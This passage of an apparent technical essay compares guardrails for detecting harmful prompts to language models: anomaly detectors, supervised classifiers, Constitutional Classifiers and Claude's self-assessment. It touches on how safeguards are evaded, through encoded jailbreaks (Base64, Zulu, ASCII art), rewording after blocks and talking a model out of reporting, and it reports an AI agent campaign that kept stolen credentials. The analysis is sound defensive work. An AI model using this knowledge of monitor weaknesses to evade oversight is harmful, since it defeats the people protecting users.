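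The 100 labelled prompts used to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold may also matter a great deal when harmful prompts are common. Without labels, a dataset that is 90% harmful can't be distinguished from one that is 10% harmful, because both contain one large group and one small one, but even a few labels can show which group is harmful.

The results for the two highest percentages, 70% and 90%, are also harder to interpret. The researchers say they kept all 1,275 benign training prompts and varied the number of harmful ones. A 70% harmful mixture would then need 2,975 harmful prompts, and a 90% mixture would need 11,475, but the training data contained only 1,326. The researchers must have repeated harmful prompts, removed benign ones or used other data, and any of these could affect the results. The figures up to 50% don't have this problem.

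VLMGuard reached an AUROC of 0.911 when harmful and benign prompts came from the same collection, which addresses the common concern that a detector is recognising where prompts came from rather than whether they are harmful. A text-only version reached 0.797 on prompts that often depend on an image. The method may therefore be useful for finding harm in contaminated traffic, but its results at high contamination come from one pair of benchmarks, one model and one set of labelled choices.

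### Labels become cheap

When harmful prompts are common, an operator can use the simpler method of reading a random sample of traffic. If 5% of prompts are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about 500 harmful ones. If only 0.01% are harmful, the sample contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

| Prevalence | Harmful prompts in a sample of 10,000 | Prompts to read to find 500 | Time at one minute each |
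|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 42 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500,000 | 8,300 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 million | 83,000 hours |

If 5% of prompts are harmful, one reviewer could collect 500 harmful examples in about a month of full-time work, along with 9,500 benign ones from the same traffic. At 0.01%, collecting 500 harmful examples would take one person about 40 years. The main reason to use an unsupervised detector is that labels are scarce, which is no longer true when harm is common. Supervised training also doesn't treat prompts as harmless just because they are frequent, so the harmful prompts that mask one another in an anomaly detector become additional training examples.

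Five hundred examples won't always be enough, but Liang and colleagues needed only 100 harmful ones to train the classifiers inside their detector. Labelling all the training data doesn't guarantee a better result. When Fang and colleagues compared VLMGuard with a classifier trained on fully labelled data, the classifier did slightly better on two test collections and slightly worse on a third.

Operators can collect labels for training an anomaly detector's replacement by reading only the exchanges that the detector flags. If FreqMask-KM's results on LLaMA3 are a guide, this would reduce the reading at a prevalence of 0.01% from 10,000 exchanges per harmful one, under random sampling, to about 1,100. The labels would cover only the kinds of harm that the detector catches, so operators would still need some randomly chosen prompts to find the others.

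Overall prevalence can also mislead when it combines very different harms. On a service where 5% of prompts are harmful, nearly all of those might be sexual content or insults, while only one prompt in 100,000 might be a request for help with a biological weapon. A sample of 10,000 prompts would contain many examples of the common harms but probably none of the rare one.

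## When an anomaly detector is the right guardrail

An operator may still want an anomaly detector for a harm too rare to appear in a random sample. The detector is worth using if harm is rare in the reference set, normal use is narrow and stable, harmful prompts score as unusual, the operator can tolerate flags on new but harmless prompts, and flagged prompts get a second look instead of being blocked. An operator can test these conditions with a few months of its own traffic and about a hundred harmful prompts.

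### Testing the conditions

To estimate how rare harmful prompts are in the reference set, the operator has to read a random sample. If a sample of n prompts contains no harmful ones, contamination is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Reading 600 prompts at a minute each takes ten hours and, if all are harmless, puts contamination below about 0.5%. But a sample of this size would probably miss twenty copies of one attack in a large reference set, and twenty copies are enough to mislead some nearest-neighbour detectors. The operator should also group near-copies and read one prompt from each group.

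An operator can use past traffic to check whether normal use is stable, for example by fitting the detector to March's prompts, setting a threshold that 1% of held-out March prompts exceed, and then scoring April's. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a 5% flag rate in April would mean that false alarms had grown about fivefold in a month. To test how broad normal use is, the operator can leave one department, language or product feature out of the reference set and measure what share of its prompts the detector flags. That share gives a rough idea of how the detector will treat the next unexpected group of users.

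The operator needs perhaps 100 confirmed or realistic harmful prompts to check that harmful prompts score as unusual. None of them should have been used to choose the settings, and each needs a harmless counterpart of the same form, like the bomb and bread requests. If the detector flags 60 of 100 harmful prompts, its true-positive rate for prompts of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. If it also flags 55 of the harmless counterparts, its flags mostly reflect the prompts' form.

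A shadow deployment is the best test of whether false alarms are tolerable. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on live traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. An operator doing the same with an anomaly detector should count flags separately for each language, feature and user group.

The operator also has to check how well reviewers handle flagged prompts. One way is to plant known harmful and harmless prompts among them and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers judge them. Reviewers who have seen only false alarms for weeks may stop reading carefully, as Axelsson expected of network operators, and miss harmful prompts that the detector correctly flagged.

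### An HR assistant and a public chatbot

Suppose one company gives its employees an assistant for questions about leave, pay and benefits, and another runs a chatbot for the public. Suppose also that in both, 0.1% of prompts are harmful and a detector catches half of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. These assumptions are rather generous for the chatbot.

| Per day | HR assistant | Public chatbot |
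|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Harmful prompts | 2 | 10,000 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 1 | 5,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 20 | 99,900 |
| Reading time at one minute each | 21 minutes | about 1,750 hours |

Precision is about 5% in both cases. That is acceptable for the HR assistant, because one person can read every flag in a morning. The chatbot would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, so a model would have to read the flags first, and the operator might reasonably consider having that model read every prompt instead.

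Anomaly detection also suits the narrow assistant because its policy can forbid everything outside its job, including harmless requests. Unusual prompts and forbidden prompts then overlap much more than they do on a general chatbot.

In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) tested a detector of this kind. He fitted one-class support vector machines to the activations of two small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on 20 texts about machine learning or AI safety. He used another 20 labelled prompts to set the threshold and a final 20 to test it. Half of the test prompts were on topic, such as a question about the parts of an LSTM cell (a component of some neural networks), and the rest were off topic, such as a request for a margarita recipe. Activations from several layers of each model separated the two groups very well.

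The experiment supports the narrow case but is far too small to settle it. Even a detector that caught all ten off-topic prompts could have a true-positive rate as low as 74%, and one that flagged none of the ten on-topic prompts could have a false-positive rate as high as 26%. Results also varied between layers, and picking the best layer after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. Pan calls the study exploratory. The test also used off-topic prompts such as a margarita recipe, which is very far from machine learning, whereas an HR assistant's off-topic prompts might be closer to its subject, such as questions about employment law or a partner's pension.

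A request can be on topic and still be harmful. An employee who asks for a colleague's home address "to send flowers" uses the same vocabulary as an ordinary HR request, so the detector probably won't flag it. The company would do better not to give the assistant access to other people's records.

A false positive can be more serious in HR than elsewhere. An employee's first report of harassment may be the most unusual prompt the assistant receives all month. An automatic block would turn away someone who needs help, and a flag could send the complaint to the person it is about. Even in a narrow deployment, the operator has to decide who reads the flagged prompts as well as how many to flag.

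### Refitting after a change

Benign shift had a large effect in tests, where one detector flagged most of the new harmless examples on four of six models. An HR department at least knows when many changes are coming. If yearly health insurance enrolment accounts for 20% of prompts and the detector flags half of those, reviewers get 200 extra flags a day. Reading them takes more than three hours, but the reviewers will recognise the cause at once. On the public chatbot, a new feature with 1% of the traffic would add about 50,000 flags a day at the same rate, and it would be one of many unannounced changes.

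A jump in the daily number of flags gives an early warning that the prompts have changed. At 2,000 prompts a day and a 1% flag rate, the detector flags an average of 20 a day with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 35 flags in a day would be very unusual if nothing had changed. The cause could be an attack or a new benefits scheme, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts before refitting the detector. Refitting automatically after every jump could train it to treat an attack as normal.

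Refitting has a less obvious trap. To keep the reference set clean, an operator might add only the prompts that the detector passed. But then the new reference set lacks the most unusual 1% of harmless prompts, the next detector has a narrower idea of normal, and with each round it becomes harder for new kinds of harmless prompt to get in. A safer procedure is to:

1. collect recent prompts, limiting how many come from any one account;
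2. have a judge or reviewer check the flagged ones, remove those that are harmful and keep the rest;
3. fit the new detector and set its threshold on fresh prompts that took no part in the fitting;
4. score the stored collection of harmful prompts again;
5. run the old and new detectors side by side for a few days and read the prompts on which they disagree.

Before a planned launch, staff can write prompts for the new feature and add them to the reference set, though real users will soon ask things the staff didn't think of. Changing the main model takes more work if the detector uses that model's activations. The old reference activations are useless for the new model, so the operator should treat the detector as a new one. A detector that uses embeddings from a separate model needs only a routine check and can stay as it is, provided users don't change what they ask.

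### Guardrails that judge harm directly

Anomaly detection should be judged against the alternatives, which have improved considerably. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's supervised guardrail, refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%. The January 2026 version flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment and added only 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design did. If the earlier design still added about 23%, the new one adds less than 1%. The new design explains only part of the fall in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the old one.

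People paid to break the new classifier system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. No comparable test exists for a one-class detector of harmful prompts. On the public chatbot in the example, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 flags a day instead of 104,900. But these classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an operator worried about fraud or harassment would need others.

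A newer method covers far more kinds of harm. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

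The 78% measures agreement with another model, which makes mistakes, so the share of truly harmful conversations caught could be higher or lower. If that figure is accurate, a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 78, compared with 9 for FreqMask-KM on LLaMA3, though the two tests used very different data. Even then, if 0.1% of conversations are harmful, only about 7% of flagged conversations would be harmful. Reviewers can use the priority scores to help decide which to read first.

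A Chinese news article about the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Anthropic also tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. This cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers learn which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so attackers don't find out they have been flagged. An anomaly detector that blocked prompts would likewise show attackers what to change.

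### Cost, independence and undescribed attacks

If a general model can judge harm directly, an operator needs a specific reason to measure unusualness as well. Saving computation used to be the obvious reason. A distance calculation on activations takes almost no computation, but a supervised probe also takes little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Self-assessment also adds little computation, because the model still has the conversation in its working memory and writes only a few more tokens. 凤凰网 puts the increase at under 2%.

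Cost still matters to some operators. Self-assessment depends heavily on model quality. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the largest caught 96%. This fits the view of Mariaccia and colleagues that detecting misuse is a capability that improves as models become more powerful. A company that runs a small model on its own machines can't expect Anthropic's results, and might find an embedding detector cheaper than sending every conversation to a stronger model. However, detectors that use a small model's activations may also be weak. FreqMask-KM caught only 29% of unsafe examples on the smallest model in its tests, even at a looser threshold.

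A better reason to use an anomaly detector is its independence. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that an attacker who has talked a model into cooperating may also have talked it out of reporting the conversation. A separate moderation model understands less but was not part of that conversation. An anomaly detector is more independent still, because it uses a distance formula, which cannot follow a prompt's instruction to mark everything as safe. An attacker can still look for wording that scores as normal, but wording that also persuades the model should be harder to find.

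Combining guardrails helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. But their probe was nearly as good as the classifier. A much weaker detector can also make different mistakes just by making more of them, so the operator should count how many confirmed harmful prompts the anomaly detector catches that the other guardrails miss, and how many false alarms it raises for each of those catches.

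The remaining reason to use an anomaly detector is that it might catch attacks nobody has described. Self-assessment has weakened this argument too. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the self-assessment training data, the model's ability to detect them hardly fell. This doesn't fully test detection of unknown attacks, since a language model has read a great deal about fraud before anyone trains it to report fraud. The model also learned self-assessment from a stronger Claude model, so it is likely to miss what that model misses.

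Anomaly detection may be most useful for prompts whose format keeps the judge from recognizing the harm. Most guardrails missed harmful requests drawn in ASCII art, which would stand out in almost any reference set. On an HR assistant, flagging such prompts causes few false alarms because employees wouldn't normally write them. On a public chatbot, the detector would also flag prompts from programmers and people who like ASCII art, so a judge that can decode the flagged prompts has to check them.

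### Letting a judge confirm the anomalies

These reasons favor a combined design. The anomaly detector scores every prompt, a stronger model classifies the ones it flags, and a person reviews those the model labels harmful or uncertain. Confirmed harmful prompts become training examples for a supervised classifier, and confirmed harmless ones go into the reference set. Over time, the classifier should take over detecting familiar attacks, leaving the anomaly detector to look for new ones.

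The effect of an anomaly detector depends on whether it gives the judge extra prompts to check or limits the judge to the prompts it flags. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones. If the judge checks every prompt, it catches 900 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it checks only the prompts flagged by a detector with FreqMask-KM's rates on LLaMA3, it has about 50,000 to check, and 45% of its alarms are correct instead of 8%. But it catches only 411 harmful prompts, because the detector fails to flag 543. An operator who can run a fast classifier on all traffic should therefore keep it, and use the anomaly detector to select some of the prompts that the classifier passes for the judge to check. The judge should also check a small random sample of the rest, because otherwise the operator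 will never learn which harmful prompts both the classifier and the detector miss.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system that learns from anomalies in this way, but without the judge. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose Australian customers ask an assistant about invoices and payments. They started by testing LlamaGuard-8B, a version of Meta's safety classifier, which caught 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12 of the same prompts in Base64.

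AdaptiveGuard is a small GPT-2 model that serves as both classifier and anomaly detector. The researchers trained the classifier on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters, like most of Transurban's customer queries. They used another 17,176 jailbreak prompts to train the model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, it computes the Mahalanobis distances to the centres of the safe and unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold. An anomaly here is a prompt unlike both familiar harmless prompts and familiar harmful ones. The classifier handles plainly worded harm, which is a sensible division of work because such prompts may not be anomalous.

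The test contained 1,050 jailbreaks, made by applying ten attack methods to unsafe prompts, and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although its threshold was set to flag only 1% of its training prompts. If 0.1% of live prompts were jailbreaks, fewer than 3% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks. Jailbreak templates also tend to be much longer than 100 characters, so a length limit might have caught many of them.

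The system adapted quickly. For each attack, Yang and colleagues held out 50 jailbreaks for testing and fed the remaining 50 or so to the model one at a time, updating a small part of its weights after each. It reached its highest detection rate on the held-out jailbreaks after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. Attacks using fixed templates took the fewest updates, while those using Base64 or translation into Zulu took more. When the researchers updated a single model on all ten attacks in sequence, it caught every held-out jailbreak. However, they tested it on each attack immediately after training on it, so this result doesn't show whether it could still catch the first attack after learning the tenth.

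A guardrail can also appear to adapt by flagging everything as unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.85 throughout the updates, which suggests that it did not start flagging many more of them. But two thirds of those prompts were unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged them all would score about 0.80 if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect. LlamaGuard and a version of AdaptiveGuard with all its weights retrained both scored 0.80. The share of safe prompts that each guardrail wrongly flags would be more useful.

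AdaptiveGuard's updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified, but flags from live traffic would include false alarms. If most flagged prompts are harmless and the system learns each one as an example of harm, it will soon block customers whose questions are merely unusual. The judge is therefore the most important part of the combined design to keep. AdaptiveGuard's results suggest that, with a judge in place, a few dozen confirmed examples of a new attack may be enough to teach a classifier to recognise it, at least when the examples share a template.

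### Misuse that no single prompt reveals

A detector that scores prompts one at a time can't detect misuse like the Russia-based buyer's, in which each request looks ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic now offers business customers a service that looks for patterns across requests in conversations stored in the customer's own cloud. It alerts the customer's security team with a report that contains no prompts or responses.

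Counting flags per account can make even a weak detector useful. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless prompts and 45.7% of harmful ones, and the operator investigates any account with at least 10 flags in 50 prompts. If errors were independent, only about one innocent account in 6,300 would reach that threshold, while an account that sent 50 harmful prompts almost always would. But errors can be correlated, so an innocent user who writes in a rare language could reach 10 flags in an afternoon. And if each harmful request looks ordinary, the detector flags only about 5% of those too, or two or three in 50, which is well below the threshold.

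The operator also has to choose what to compare an account with. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. A detector trained only on that customer's traffic might well have classified the abuse as normal, but a comparison with other customers could have exposed it.

For detecting stolen accounts, it is better to compare an account's traffic with the customer's own history. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anomaly detection suits this problem unusually well because a thief is likely to behave differently from the owner, even when every request is permissible. A new project can change an account's behaviour just as abruptly, but the operator can ask the customer about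 the change.

Misuse can also be spread over many accounts. In a distillation attack, a company secretly collects a model's answers to train a copy. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), attackers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, so their combined traffic looks odd only after the operator links the accounts. This requires records of who sent what. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to store an ID with each call and to consider giving each user an ID. For longer tasks, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, uses Anthropic's layered summaries to monitor models that operate a computer.

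### Choosing a guardrail

The table summarizes the conditions, with rough boundaries at 1% and 5%. An operator should apply it separately to each kind of harm. Between the boundaries, the choice depends mainly on how much traffic the operator can label.

| Prevalence | Use | Labelled harmful prompts | Response to a flag | Suitable guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Any | None | Any | None yet: label a random sample first |
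| Below 1% | Narrow and stable | About 100, for testing | A person reads it | One-class detector, refitted after product changes |
| Below 1% | Narrow and stable | About 100, for testing | Automatic block | Access controls and a model that checks whether the request is in scope |
| Below 1% | Broad or changing | Few | A model or person reads it | General model as judge, with an anomaly detector to send it extra prompts |
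| Below 1% | Broad or changing | Many, real or synthetic | Automatic block | Supervised classifier, with a second stage to confirm its flags |
| Above 5% | Any | Easy to collect from a random sample | Any | Supervised classifier trained on that sample |
| Any, but visible only across requests | Any | Few | Investigation of the account | Monitoring of accounts and linked groups of accounts |
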